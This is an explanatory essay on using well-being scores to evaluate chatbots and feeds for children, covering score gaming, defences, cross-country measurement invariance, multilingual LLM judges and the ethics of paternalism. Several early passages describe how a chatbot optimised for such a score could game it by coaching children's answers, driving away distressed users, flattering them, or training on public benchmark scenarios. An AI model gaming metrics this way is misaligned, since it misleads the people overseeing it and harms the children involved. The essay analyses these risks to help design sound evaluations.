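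If she chats for half an hour a day, the second version improves her mood by 2 points for that half hour. Suppose her mood is 0.2 points lower for the other 14.5 hours she is awake, because she and her friend still aren't speaking. Her average mood over the day changes by

(0.5 × 2 − 14.5 × 0.2) / 15 ≈ −0.13

The comfort is real and worth something to her, but the app records a 2-point gain on a day that got slightly worse. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it.

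A question about life as a whole would be harder to influence in this way. Stray argues that people's answers depend little on their immediate mood. For the same reason, the answers change too slowly and too little to guide weekly product changes, so a team that needs quick results will be tempted to go back to asking about mood.

### Ways to raise a well-being score

A company can raise its score a lot by choosing when to survey children. If children rate their lives at 7.0 on weekdays and 7.5 at weekends, a survey spread evenly over the week will average 7.14. Moving it to Saturday raises the score by 0.36 points, or 0.18 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 2. That is more than most product changes could plausibly achieve. An app can even survey a child just after they have won a game. The company can also lower the starting score by running the first survey in exam week.

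The average also rises when unhappy children leave. Suppose an app has 10,000 users, and 1,000 rate their lives at 4 while the rest rate theirs at 8. The average is 7.6. If half of the unhappy children stop using the app, the average rises to about 7.8. A chatbot that was cold to distressed children would improve its score by driving them away. An automated search could find this strategy without anyone noticing, because the children who could have revealed it no longer answer the survey.

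A chatbot can coach a child's answers in ways that a paper questionnaire can't. The crude method is to remind her of the nicest thing that happened this week and then ask about her life. A subtler method is to keep telling her, over months, that things are going well and that other people have it worse. She may then rate the same life an 8 that she used to rate a 6, and even an independent survey would record an improvement.

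If the score combines several dimensions, a product can also offset harm in one with an easy gain in another. Suppose an app raises the score for positive emotions by 10 points and lowers the score for relationships by 6. If the overall score is the average of five equally weighted dimensions, it rises by 0.8 points. The size of the gain depends on the weights, and an optimiser will tend to favour the dimension where it can raise the overall score most easily.

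Because benchmarks such as ImpactBench are public, a developer can do something similar to what the Texarkana contractors did and train a model on the published scenarios, or on close imitations. If a rule says the child must do at least one step of her homework herself, the model could learn to satisfy it by asking her to copy out the equation and then solving it for her. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a real case, from work by Wahi (2026), of a system that identifies defects. A revised prompt mimicked the wording of the expected rationales, which raised the system's score for matching them from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system became no more precise at finding defects.

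### How well the defences work

Keeping a measure secret can limit gaming, but *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) finds that this works best for a measure used once and then replaced, like a new exam each year, because people gradually infer what earns rewards. Secrecy also makes a measure look unfair and weakens trust. For a test of chatbots, a reasonable compromise is to publish the dimensions and scoring rules but keep the scenarios private. The evaluator must also limit how often a company can submit a model, since a developer who gets a score for each of 1,000 versions can learn to game the test without seeing the scenarios.

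Setting a minimum for each dimension stops the trade between emotions and relationships. It also removes the reward for pushing any score to an extreme, which is where proxies tend to fail. But a limit can become a target. Manheim gives the example of airlines, which now schedule flight crews to work as close as possible to the maximum hours allowed. Minimum scores are also unreliable when the measurements are noisy. A good product with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of eight independent tests will pass all eight only 43 per cent of the time, so companies will ask for retests. But given ten attempts, a bad product with a 10 per cent chance of passing overall has a 65 per cent chance of passing at least once.

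Using more measures helps only if they fail in different ways. Manheim gives the example of a school that tests extra subjects, which doesn't stop pupils from cheating. Likewise, ten well-being questions are little better than one if the chatbot asks them all at the end of a pleasant conversation. A better addition would be a measure the chatbot can't easily influence, such as how much the child sleeps or whether her teacher sees her with friends.

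An independent survey would prevent the company from choosing when children are surveyed or leaving out unhappy children who have quit, though it would not undo months of coaching. An outside organisation would choose a random day, word the questions itself and contact children outside the app. It would need the company's account records to draw its sample from everyone who used the product at the start of the year, including those who have since left.

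Delayed follow-up is the best protection against short-lived gains. In the example of the two friends, a survey two weeks later could show whether they had made up. Delayed follow-up has the usual drawbacks of a long trial, but the company can still use quick measures for everyday decisions if it keeps checking them against the follow-up results.

The simplest defence is to monitor well-being without optimising for it. Developers would tune the product for something else, such as correct answers, and check the well-being survey a few times a year for problems. This keeps the measure informative because nobody is searching for ways to raise it. The separation is hard to maintain, though. Managers who keep only the updates that were followed by good survey results are still optimising for the survey, but slowly. Optimising slowly does reduce the exaggeration. In the example of the 100 versions,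 choosing between four instead of 100 would cut the average exaggeration from 1.8 units to 0.7.

All these defences work better if somebody tries to cheat first. Manheim recommends that designers imagine how people could game a metric before they adopt it. A company could give a small team a month to raise the well-being score without helping any children, and then fix the weaknesses the team exploited.

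### Would it still be better than engagement?

In the article for Partnership on AI, Stray responds to these objections that doing nothing is also a mistake, because large-scale optimisation is already happening. We can use the example of the 100 versions to make a rough comparison between a flawed well-being score and engagement. Picking the version with the highest score gives an average true gain of 2.51 times the correlation between the score and the true effect. A score that is half noise has a correlation of 0.71 with the true effect, which gives the gain of 1.8. If engagement has a correlation of 0.1, picking the most engaging version gains only 0.25 on average, and if the correlation is −0.1, it loses 0.25. On these assumptions, even a very noisy well-being score is a far better target than engagement.

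The well-being score's advantage over engagement can disappear when a company searches through more versions. In the example with the compliment, the best of ten versions by well-being score was 0.9 units better than average, compared with 0.15 for engagement at a correlation of 0.1. With 1,000 versions, the one with the highest well-being score was 1 unit worse than average, while the one with the highest engagement was still 0.3 units better. This comparison favours engagement because it leaves out engagement's own harmful tricks, such as videos that start automatically late at night. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar result, that a sufficiently capable system pursuing an imperfect goal will do worse than the status quo, but one with sufficiently limited capabilities can do better.

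There is some evidence that other targets can work. Bernstein and colleagues describe how to turn a social science scale into instructions for a language model, check the model's ratings against those of trained people, and use them to rank a feed. In experiments with American partisans, ranking posts using a scale of antidemocratic attitudes reduced hostility between the parties compared with ranking by engagement. The researchers measured hostility in the participants rather than in the posts, so the improvement wasn't just a better score on the target. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes an experiment in which Facebook volunteers' direct feedback changes their feeds over several months.

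Facebook's experience is weaker evidence against well-being targets than it first appears, because the company optimised for predicted comments and reshares, which are forms of engagement. It kept the formula after its own surveys found that many people thought their feeds had got worse. Critics can reply that well-being targets usually give way to engagement. Well-being is slow and expensive to measure, so a team that has to rank billions of posts will replace it with a quicker measure, probably a form of engagement. Stray himself thinks Facebook made its choice because of cost and poor fit.

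The best use of a well-being score depends on how hard the company intends to optimise for it. The score is a better basis than engagement for choosing between a few versions that people designed for good reasons, especially if the company later checks its choice against an independent survey. But it is a poor reward for a training process that tries millions of replies, because that process is much more likely to find replies that raise the score with a compliment.

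## Do scores mean the same across countries, languages and ages?

Many chatbots and feeds reach children in dozens of countries. Companies can use one well-being score for all of them only if the measure has measurement invariance, meaning that equal scores reflect equal levels of well-being in different groups. Otherwise a company may conclude that its chatbot is making teenagers in one country unhappy when they are just using the scale differently.

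### Three levels of invariance

The level of invariance depends on how much of the equation behind a score, including its intercept and loading, stays the same across groups. *Measurement Invariance of the WHO-5 Well-Being Index* (Cosma, Költő and colleagues, 2022) describes the three levels that researchers usually test, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What is the same in every country | What a company can compare |
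|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | Whether well-being goes up or down with something else, such as sleep, within each country |
| Metric | The loadings as well | The size of such relationships, and changes in well-being |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of well-being |

Suppose children in two countries answer the same life-satisfaction question (the numbers are invented). The intercept is 7.0 in country A and 6.5 in country B, and the loadings are 1.0 and 0.7. Children of average satisfaction answer 7.0 in A and 6.5 in B, so the children in B look less satisfied even though they are equally satisfied.

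A new app then raises satisfaction by 0.5 standard deviations in both countries. The average answers change by

A: (7.0 + 1.0 × 0.5) − 7.0 = 0.5

B: (6.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) − 6.5 = 0.35

Comparing changes removes the half-point error because the intercepts cancel out. But the same real gain still looks 30 per cent smaller in B, so the company might wrongly conclude that the app suits children in A better. Converting the changes to effect sizes reduces this difference but doesn't eliminate it. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1.2 in both countries, the effect sizes are 0.32 in A and 0.25 in B, and a trial in B needs about 60 per cent more children than one in A to detect the same gain.

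A cut-off can make a difference in intercepts look larger. If answers are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 2, and the average is 7.0 in A and 6.5 in B, about 77 per cent of children in A and 69 per cent in B score above UNICEF's cut-off of 5, even if there is no real difference between the two groups.

### One question can't be tested

Researchers test invariance by fitting the equation to several questions in every country at once. They first let loadings and intercepts vary between countries, then require equal loadings, and then equal intercepts as well. They reject a requirement if it makes the equation fit the answers clearly worse. Many use the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit, and reject a requirement if it lowers the CFI by more than 0.01.

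This method detects questions whose answers are out of line with the rest. If children in B answer four questions just like children in A but score much lower on a fifth, the fifth probably works differently in B. With only one question, researchers can't tell whether children in B are less satisfied or the question works differently there. They therefore can't use this method on PISA's life-satisfaction question alone, although it is the obvious candidate for judging products. In *Why and how to measure children's subjective well‑being* (2026), the OECD accepts the single question from the age of 15, but notes that a short scale lets researchers test whether groups are comparable.

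A scale with several questions can pass the test and still give misleading comparisons. If modesty lowers the answers to every question in B by the same amount, the result will look like a real difference in well-being in the model.

Small differences in wording may matter as well. In the Health Behaviour in School-aged Children survey (HBSC), 11-, 13- and 15-year-olds in over 40 countries place their lives on a ladder from the worst to the best possible life. Marquez, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Cantril Ladder or Overall Life Satisfaction?*, asked 6,445 students at 38 International Baccalaureate schools both the ladder question and a satisfaction question like PISA's. The averages were practically identical, but the two answers had a correlation of only 0.71. French-speaking students rated their satisfaction 0.23 points higher than their place on the ladder, while English and Spanish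 speakers showed no significant difference. About 94 per cent of the French speakers came from two schools in Canada, so the gap could be an effect of those schools just as well as of language.

The choice of question may affect whether well-being seems to be rising or falling. In the mid-to-late 2010s, 15-year-olds' ratings fell in several countries on PISA's question but rose on HBSC's ladder. Marquez and colleagues mention other possible reasons for the discrepancy, including different samples, different survey dates and the academic test that accompanies PISA's questionnaire.

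### What invariance studies have found

Children's Worlds is an international survey that asks children aged 8 to 12 about their own lives. Casas and González-Carrasco (2021) tested four of its scales in *Analysing Comparability of Four Multi-Item Well-being Psychometric Scales Among 35 Countries*. Only one, which has five items about life as a whole, reached metric invariance. It reached only partial scalar invariance, because the item "Things in my life are excellent" seemed very sensitive to a country's wealth. They advise against comparing overall scores on the other three scales between countries, but found that all three worked very well within a country.

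In *Mental health measures among adolescents in 12 low‐ and middle‐income countries*, Albajara Sáenz, Kurten and colleagues (2025) tested the survey's psychological well-being scale on internet users aged 12 to 17 in Africa and Southeast Asia. The CFI fell from 0.962 to 0.948 when they required equal loadings, and to 0.796 when they also required equal intercepts. The scale therefore narrowly failed the test for equal loadings and clearly failed the one for equal intercepts. A four-question anxiety scale failed even the configural test, although the usual cut-offs were not designed for the statistical method used there.

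A ranking of these countries would depend heavily on which question was used. Vietnam had the highest median life satisfaction (9 out of 10) and the lowest rate of loneliness, but 35 per cent of its adolescents reported feeling depressed in the past week, more than in seven of the other countries. Tanzania had the lowest median life satisfaction (5), but its median anxiety score was zero, the same as Vietnam's. These may be real differences between aspects of well-being, or the words may mean different things in different countries. It isn't possible to test which explanation is right, because life satisfaction and depression were each measured with a single question.

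HBSC has also used the WHO-5, a scale with five statements about the past two weeks, such as "I have felt calm and relaxed". Cosma and colleagues found that it failed the configural test across 15 countries. Answers about feeling cheerful and feeling calm were more closely related than the model allowed. Without the statement about cheerfulness, the scale reached metric invariance, and it reached partial scalar invariance once the researchers let two of the four intercepts differ between countries. Sischka and colleagues (2025) then tested the full scale on HBSC's next survey, which covered 43 countries, and found that it reached metric invariance. The two teams partly disagree about how good a fit needs to be, so a scale can fail in one paper and pass in another even when the data are similar.

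Failing the scalar test also shows little about how large the error is, which Sischka's team estimated. In the worst case, pupils in England and pupils with the same well-being in another country would differ by an average of 0.79 points on this scale from 0 to 25. Country averages ranged from 12.7 in Poland to 19.8 in Tajikistan, and correcting for measurement differences barely changed their order. The WHO-5 is therefore good enough for rough comparisons between these countries, but not for comparing a product's effects through average scores in different countries. If the standard deviation is 5 points, an error of 0.79 points is 0.16 standard deviations, about three times the effect of 0.05 that a large chatbot trial might look for.

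Two studies of 2018 PISA data reached different results. *Measuring student well-being in adolescence* (Courtney, Hernández‑Torrano and colleagues) compared nine countries in pairs on a range of well-being questions. Metric invariance held in nine of the 36 pairs and scalar invariance in one. *The gender gap in adolescent mental health* (Campbell, Bann and Patalay, 2021) reports that measures of distress, positive feelings and meaning were invariant by gender and region across 73 countries. The two studies grouped the questions differently, and regions can look alike on average even when the countries within them differ. The pairwise tests are more relevant to a company that operates in particular countries.

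The most favourable result is for the youngest children. In *Filling the 8-Year-Old Gap in the Study of Well-Being*, a six-question version of the Children's Worlds scale reached scalar invariance across 18 countries after the researchers left out Chile. The evidence for KIDSCREEN is less clear. According to *Measuring child and adolescent well-being in Denmark*, its developers found that most questions worked much the same across countries and a few clearly did not, but they did not report which of the ten questions in the short version did not.

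| Measure | Who answered | Countries | What held across countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life as a whole, five questions (Casas and González-Carrasco) | Ages 10 and 12 | 35 | Metric, and scalar in part |
| Psychological well-being, six questions (Albajara Sáenz and colleagues) | About 10,900, ages 12–17 | 11 | Configural |
| Anxiety, four questions (Albajara Sáenz and colleagues) | 11,912, ages 12–17 | 12 | None |
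| WHO-5 without one question (Cosma and colleagues) | 74,071, ages 11, 13 and 15 | 15 | Metric, and scalar in part |
| Full WHO-5 (Sischka) | 259,389, ages 11, 13 and 15 | 43 | Metric |
| PISA well-being questions (Courtney and colleagues) | 61,722, age 15 | 9 | Metric in 9 of 36 pairs, scalar in 1 |
| Life as a whole, six questions (*Filling the 8-Year-Old Gap in the Study of Well-Being*) | 20,822, age 8 | 19 | Scalar without Chile |

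### Why children answer differently

Translation is the simplest reason scores can differ in meaning. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) notes that measurement specialists treat a translated questionnaire as a separate instrument that needs its own test. Words that a dictionary treats as equivalent, such as those for "lonely" and "alone", can describe very different experiences.

Response styles are another cause. Some people tend to choose the ends of a scale and others stay near the middle, and the question's format also affects this. In the study by Marquez and colleagues, 38.6 per cent of students answered 8 or more on the satisfaction question, compared with 32.8 per cent on the ladder, and answers from 0 to 3 were also more common on the satisfaction question. A company that used the ladder in one country and the satisfaction question in another would find more very happy and more very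 unhappy children in the second country, even if the two groups were identical.

Such effects can be very hard to separate from real suffering. In the survey of 12 countries, 53 per cent of adolescents in Uganda and 39 per cent in Kenya answered yes to at least one of four questions about suicidal thoughts or attempts in the past year, compared with 7 per cent in Vietnam. *Children's social connections, internet usage and mental health during the COVID-19 pandemic*, which uses the same survey, takes the high rates on all four questions as a sign that scores are not comparable between countries. Albajara Sáenz and colleagues also advise caution, but point to strict pandemic rules, poverty, locusts and political instability at the time as possible causes. Attempting suicide was still a crime in Uganda and Kenya, which would probably make young people less willing to answer yes. Dismissing the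 figures as a measurement problem could mean ignoring thousands of children in danger.

Children and their families also have different ideas of a good life. The Children's Worlds psychological scale includes the statement "I have enough choice about how I spend my time". A 13-year-old who looks after her brothers every afternoon might disagree with it whether she is miserable or proud of her role in the family. If many children in her country are proud of such a role, the statement has a low loading there, meaning that it is only weakly related to the well-being the scale is meant to measure. An app that freed up her afternoons would then raise her score for choice more than it improved her life.

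The OECD acknowledges the criticism that some widely used measures rely too much on Western, individualistic assumptions, and suggests adding questions about well-being that people share with others. Its working paper *Globally inclusive measures of subjective well being* finds that the evidence behind its 2013 guidelines came from many countries but had important gaps. Existing measures tend to miss calm, pleasant feelings, feelings about other people, and social and relational well-being.

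Few of the measures were developed in the countries where most of the world's children live. KIDSCREEN's developers worked almost entirely in wealthy countries, and the WHO-5 study of 43 countries included no low-income country. Albajara Sáenz and colleagues found little earlier testing of children's mental health scales across low- and middle-income countries. RITEC-8 draws on a more varied group of children, but it has no scores to compare.

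### From eight to fifteen

Questions that suit 15-year-olds may not suit younger children. The OECD suggests waiting until about age 12 to ask children whether the things they do in life are worthwhile, because the question requires abstract thought. To measure autonomy from age 15, it recommends the statement "I am able to do things that I really want and value in life". For children under 12, whose scope for independent action is still growing, it prefers the Children's Worlds statement about having enough choice in how they spend their time. Younger children can report how they feel at the moment more reliably than they can judge their lives.

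International surveys measure life satisfaction with a multi-question scale for children of about 8 to 12 and with single questions for older teenagers. The OECD says this makes it hard to know whether results for the two groups are comparable. An app for ages 8 to 15 would therefore need at least two questionnaires, and nobody has linked their scores well.

Asking the same questions at every age doesn't necessarily make scores comparable. *Measuring health-related quality of life in a Chinese Mainland adolescent population* found that two versions of KIDSCREEN worked the same for boys and girls, but did not reach scalar invariance across primary, junior secondary and senior secondary pupils. In *Validation of the Chinese Version of KIDSCREEN-10 Quality of Life Questionnaire*, the question about loneliness worked differently for children aged 8 to 12 than for teenagers, as did the question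 about sadness in one version. Both questions are among the most relevant to an AI companion. The four-statement version of the WHO-5 did reach scalar invariance across ages 11, 13 and 15.

Real well-being also changes with age. In Marquez's sample, average life satisfaction was 7.0 at ages 11 to 14 and 6.3 at 15 to 18. A company that followed its young users for three years would probably see their scores fall even if its product had no effect, so it would need a comparison group of the same age.

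### LLM judges in other languages

Behavioural benchmarks do not ask children anything, but they depend on an LLM judge, which can also apply a different standard in each language. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports that Fu and Liu tested five judges in 25 languages and found an average Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of about 0.3. If half of the verdicts would match by chance, this means that verdicts on the same content in two languages match about 65 per cent of the time. Agreement was even lower in languages with little training data, and judges trained for multilingual use had the same problem.

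Some of these errors favour the product. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) cites research showing that judges give more lenient ratings in languages with fewer resources. Suppose a chatbot gives a good reply in 60 per cent of conversations in each of two languages, and the judge passes every good reply. If the judge also passes 10 per cent of the bad replies in the first language and 30 per cent in the second, the chatbot will score 64 per cent in the first and 72 per cent in the second, and so look safer in the language where the judge misses more bad replies.

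Developers don't always take the obvious precaution of checking an LLM judge against people. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, includes work that applied a judge to several languages without any human check. In another study it describes, average agreement (kappa) between an LLM judge and people was 0.49 when they chose the better of two replies, but only 0.31 when they rated replies one at a time. Agreement on the choice between two replies was very low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, which together have hundreds of millions of speakers.

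Developers can make judges more consistent. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) presents a method that improves a judge by using its conflicting verdicts on translations of the same content. This raised consistency on nearly all the tests and improved accuracy too. Accuracy needs a separate check because a judge that gave every reply the same verdict would be perfectly consistent. Taking a vote across languages instead was unreliable, and on two tests it did substantially worse than the original judge.

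A judge that scores accurately may still be applying one culture's rules everywhere. For example, a 16-year-old might ask a chatbot whether to study far from home against her parents' wishes, and the chatbot might suggest that she first find out what her family needs from her. Under a scoring rule about supporting the user's own choices, this reply might fail in every language. Parents and teenagers in some places would agree with that score, but others would find the reply sensible, so the rule itself needs testing with local people.

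### Simulated children from other cultures

The simulated users in a benchmark raise similar doubts. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* includes its prompts in several languages that differ in script and amount of training data. Comparing the responses can show whether a model answers the same question worse in another language, but not whether children who grow up speaking that language ask the same questions or would tell a chatbot about trouble at home.

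Research on simulated survey respondents suggests that language models are poor at filling this gap. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared simulated answers with the European Social Survey and found the pattern its title describes. A model that relies only on assumptions about a country will produce the same typical child repeatedly. A safety test needs to include unusual children, such as a boy who has no friends in a country known for close communities.

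Simulated respondents' answers can also change with the language of the questionnaire. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, the same simulated people answered a questionnaire in Lithuanian and English, and their answers differed by an average of 0.26 points per question. This resembles the translation problem with real respondents, except that no real person is interpreting the words. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) addresses two opposite faults in simulated populations. Flattening makes cultures too similar, and caricature exaggerates their differences. A developer who notices that simulated children in Kenya and Canada sound alike could instruct the model to make them more distinct and end up with stereotypes.

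None of these studies tested simulated children in conversation, so they can't show how inaccurate a child-safety benchmark based on them would be. But their results put the burden of proof on developers who want to use simulated children from a culture where they have consulted no real ones. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), which aims to improve such simulations, warns against using them in place of participatory research or for high-stakes decisions, which would surely include releasing a companion app to millions of children.

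### Ways to make comparisons fairer

Anchoring vignettes, which King, Murray, Salomon and Tandon described in 2004, are short stories that let researchers compare how people in different places use a scale. Children everywhere read the same stories and rate the imaginary child's life as well as their own. In the earlier example, a story about a child of average satisfaction should get 7.0 in country A and 6.5 in B, which shows the half-point difference in intercepts. A second story about a child one standard deviation more satisfied should get 8.0 in A and 7.2 in B. The two ratings differ by 1.0 point in A and 0.7 in B, so an analyst can divide the observed gain of 0.35 in B by 0.7 to recover the real gain of 0.5.

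Vignettes can make scores comparable only if children everywhere understand the stories in the same way and rate themselves as they rate others. Some children could see hardship in a story about a girl who cares for her brothers, while others find it normal. A modest child may rate her own life lower than she would rate the same life in a story. Vignettes also lengthen the questionnaire, which is a problem for 8-year-olds.

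Researchers can also combine a common core of questions with local ones. The OECD says that some areas of life seem to matter to children across countries, and that surveys can add others for a particular country. A company could compare countries on the core, which might include safety and friendship, and use the full questionnaire within each country. The international comparison would omit whatever matters most in only one place, but local questions that children and parents helped to write could still reveal harm that the core misses.

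Partial invariance means accepting that some questions work differently across groups and relying on the rest to compare them. Cosma and colleagues let the intercepts for feeling calm and feeling active vary, so their comparison depended on two statements, about waking up rested and having an interesting daily life. If school starts earlier in one country, children there may wake up tired for reasons mostly unrelated to their general well-being, and the correction could make the comparison worse. Choosing which pair of questions to trust requires knowledge of the children's lives, because statistical tests can show only that the pairs disagree.

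The safest way to judge a product is to compare it only with alternatives in the same country, language and age group. A randomised trial in B removes the effect of B's low intercept, as long as the product doesn't change how children use the scale. The low loading shrinks every version's effect by the same proportion, so real gains of 0.5 and 0.3 appear as 0.35 and 0.21, and the better version still scores higher. This approach also suits LLM judges, since the Indian-language results suggest that they are better at choosing between two replies than at scoring a single reply.

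A company can repeat the trial in each country and count where the product helps, but it should be careful about averaging the results across countries. Suppose an update lowers satisfaction by 0.4 standard deviations in country A and raises it by 0.5 in country B, with equal numbers of children in both. The real average effect is a gain of 0.05. If the survey captures the full drop in A but registers the gain in B as only 0.35, the observed average is (−0.4 + 0.35) / 2 = −0.025, and the company would record a small loss.

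Such errors become more serious if the company optimises for the global average. The same real gain adds more to the score for a child in A than for a child in B, so engineers will tend to keep changes that suit A. They may never learn that they are favouring children in A, because B's smaller score gains will look like evidence that the product works less well there.

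## Who decides what is good for a child?

People could disagree about who may use a well-being score to change a child's life even if the score meant the same thing in every country. Suppose a chatbot persuades a 14-year-old to practise the violin less and see her friends more, because friendship counts for a lot in the developer's score. Her life satisfaction may well rise, but she and her parents can still ask what entitled the company to make that choice.

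### Paternalism and children

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as limiting someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because the person acting believes it will benefit them. Consent can be missing even when nobody objects, since people may not know that someone is interfering with them. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition that includes interfering with how a person makes decisions. By that definition, a chatbot that makes a girl feel guilty so that she goes to bed is paternalistic, even though she is still free to stay up.

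John Stuart Mill thought that anyone who interferes with a sane adult for the adult's own good has to justify it, but that with a child the burden falls on whoever objects. Gheaus gives the usual reasons in *Childhood*, a survey of the philosophical debate. Children are worse than adults at practical reasoning, foreseeing the long-term consequences of their choices and controlling their emotions, and they lack stable commitments to values and aims. These abilities grow gradually, and many children may be able to govern themselves in some parts of their lives. A 13-year-old may know which classmate to trust but have little idea how she will feel after six months of using an AI companion.

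Paternalism has drawbacks even when it is justified. Gheaus describes two that other philosophers have emphasised. It frustrates children's desires and plans, and it leaves children open to domination, because they depend on adults whose power nobody fully checks. Gheaus thinks it would be wrong to eliminate domination entirely, because outsiders would have to supervise families so closely that they would destroy the intimacy children need from their parents. This is not a reason to spare a software company from scrutiny, because no child needs an intimate relationship with a company.

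Skelton suggests in *Children's Prudential Value* that excessive paternalism may damage an adolescent's life more than a young child's. For example, an app that locks at 8 p.m. may be reasonable for an 8-year-old but humiliating for a 16-year-old.

### Limiting, steering and measuring

If a company shuts down its companion app at 10 p.m., it limits a girl's choices, but she knows what happened and can complain. If the company instead makes the app's replies duller after ten, it steers her. She can still stay up, but she will probably never find out why she stopped wanting to.

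Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call this kind of influence a nudge. A nudge predictably changes what people do by changing how they encounter their options, without forbidding any of them or significantly altering the incentives. The standard example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges as a way to help people reach their own goals. That defence applies if the girl told the app in September that she wanted to be less tired at school, but not if she likes staying up and the company's experts chose the goal for her.

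Philosophers call someone a weak paternalist if they interfere only when people choose poor means to their own ends, and a strong paternalist if they also override those ends. A developer who optimises for a score designed by experts will often be a strong paternalist, perhaps without noticing.

Surveying 10,000 children about their lives intrudes on their privacy, but it doesn't change what any of them can do, so monitoring alone isn't paternalistic. Rejecting a version of a product before release limits children's choice, because they can't use it. Optimising the product for a well-being index steers children, and this use of the index is the hardest to challenge. The product might advise girls to play less violin without anyone at the company having decided that they should, because training can produce such advice if it raises the score.

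### One chatbot, several theories

Whether steering benefits a child depends on what well-being is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, philosophers usually distinguish hedonist theories, which are about how life feels, from desire theories and objective-list theories. Some philosophers combine these into hybrid theories. *Tiny happy people faring well* (Skelton, 2015) outlines one for children.

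The table applies each theory to a hypothetical case. A lonely 14-year-old girl spends two hours with a chatbot every evening and enjoys it. Some evenings they write a fantasy story together, and on others the chatbot tells her that she is more interesting than the girls in her class. She has stopped going to drama club.

| Theory | What makes her life go well | Is the chatbot good for her? | What an evaluator would measure |
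|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasant experiences | Yes, if her days as a whole feel better than they would without it | Mood throughout the day |
| Desire theory | Getting what she wants, or would want if well informed | Yes, if she would still want it after thinking about the friends she might lose | Her own goals, and whether she reaches them |
| Objective list | Goods such as friendship and play, even if she doesn't enjoy them | Probably not, if it replaces time with other children | Friendships, play, health |
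| Skelton's hybrid | Happiness in valuable relationships, intellectual activity and play | The story is, but her pleasure in the flattery has at best instrumental value | What she does, and whether she enjoys it |
| Richard Kraut's developmentalism | Enjoying the growth and use of her powers | Partly, if she enjoys becoming a better writer but loses practice with people | Skills, and enjoyment in using them |

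The objective-list answer depends on which goods are on the list. Samantha Brennan's list, which Skelton quotes, includes unstructured and imaginative play, relationships with other children and with adults, time outdoors, physical affection, and music and art. The fantasy story could count as imaginative play, but a chatbot can't provide physical affection.

One objection to the hybrid theory is that happiness seems good for a lonely girl whatever its source. Skelton replies that if her happiness has nothing to do with any of the valuable activities, it may not be so implausible to treat it as merely useful. Most theories have to treat something that looks good in itself this way. An evaluator who counts happiness as good in itself would credit a chatbot for giving her an hour of comfort after a terrible day, while one who follows the hybrid theory would credit it only if that hour helped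 her towards something else.

What is good for her also depends on her age. Skelton argues that once a child can care about how her life goes, what she cares about largely determines what is good for her. Her own opinion of the chatbot should therefore carry more weight at 14 than at 6. Skelton also thinks adolescents benefit from trying out identities, abandoning some and failing at others. A company that tracked her score every week might treat leaving drama club or an embarrassing attempt at poetry as a problem to prevent.

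The philosopher David Velleman argues that a creature that can't think of itself as persisting through time can fare well or badly only at particular moments. Small children seem to be such creatures, so his view would make momentary mood the only thing worth measuring in them. Skelton finds Velleman's view hard to believe. We can say that a child soldier had a bad childhood, not just many bad moments, whether or not she could think about her life as a whole.

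The theories agree more about extreme cases. The chatbot would get a good result under all of them if it helped the girl enjoy drama club again, and under none of them if it made her miserable and cut her off from everyone. A company can act on such cases without choosing a theory, but for the many cases in between it should say which theory its measure follows.

### Does childhood have goods of its own?

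A measure could also go wrong by counting only what helps children later. The philosopher Michael Slote holds that the typical successes and misfortunes of childhood add little to the value of a whole life. He says that if we learn that a happy and successful statesman had a miserable childhood, we still think the statesman's life was fortunate. Skelton answers that when the swimmer Katie Ledecky won an Olympic gold medal at 15, her age gave us no reason to count the victory for less.

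Gheaus calls the more general position the deficiency view. On this view, children are unfinished adults who suffer from their immaturity and have no special goods important enough to make up for it. Brennan imagines a pill that would instantly turn newborns into the adults they would have become, and on the deficiency view we should give it to them.

Those who believe childhood has special goods think that skipping it would be a loss. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue that being carefree is valuable in a child, though a flaw in most adults, and that innocence about sexuality is good in childhood. Gheaus points to curiosity, creativity and fast learning, which may depend on children's immature brains, and in *Childhood after COVID* (2022) adds unstructured time with other children. Sarah Hannan disputes much of this, arguing that fantasy play is good at any age and that sexual innocence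 can leave a child open to exploitation.

The disagreement is partly about the term "special goods", meaning goods that are valuable only for children. *The ‘Intrinsic Goods of Childhood’ and the Just Society* defends the intrinsic value of childhood but rejects the claim that such goods exist. Skelton also advises against relying on them. Missing out on sport would be bad for a young child even if it made her a slightly more rational adult, whether or not sport is also good for adults. Brennan gives the example of debates about corporal punishment, in which people ask only whether it works and forget how it affects the childhood itself.

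An evaluator needs only this weaker claim. A tutoring app used for an hour after school, five days a week for 40 weeks, takes up 200 hours of free time a year. If play is good for children now, those hours are a loss, even if the children's marks improve and nobody can find later harm.

### Children's rights and their conflicts

People can use rights to protect children without first agreeing on a theory of well-being. The main source of these rights is the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989), which generally covers everyone under 18. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights* interprets the convention for the digital environment. The committee consulted 709 children in 28 countries. Both documents mainly address governments.

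| Right | In the Convention | In the general comment |
|---|---|---|
| Best interests (Article 3) | A primary consideration in all actions concerning children | Consider all of a child's rights, and be open about the criteria |
| Evolving capacities (Article 5) | Parents guide children in a way that fits their developing abilities | Parents' monitoring should be proportionate and fit those abilities |
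| Being heard (Article 12) | Children's views get due weight for their age and maturity | Companies should involve children when they develop products |
| Information (Articles 13 and 17) | Children may seek information of all kinds and should have diverse sources | Filters should only stop harmful material |
| Privacy (Article 16) | No arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy or correspondence | No routine or indiscriminate surveillance, and the least intrusive means |

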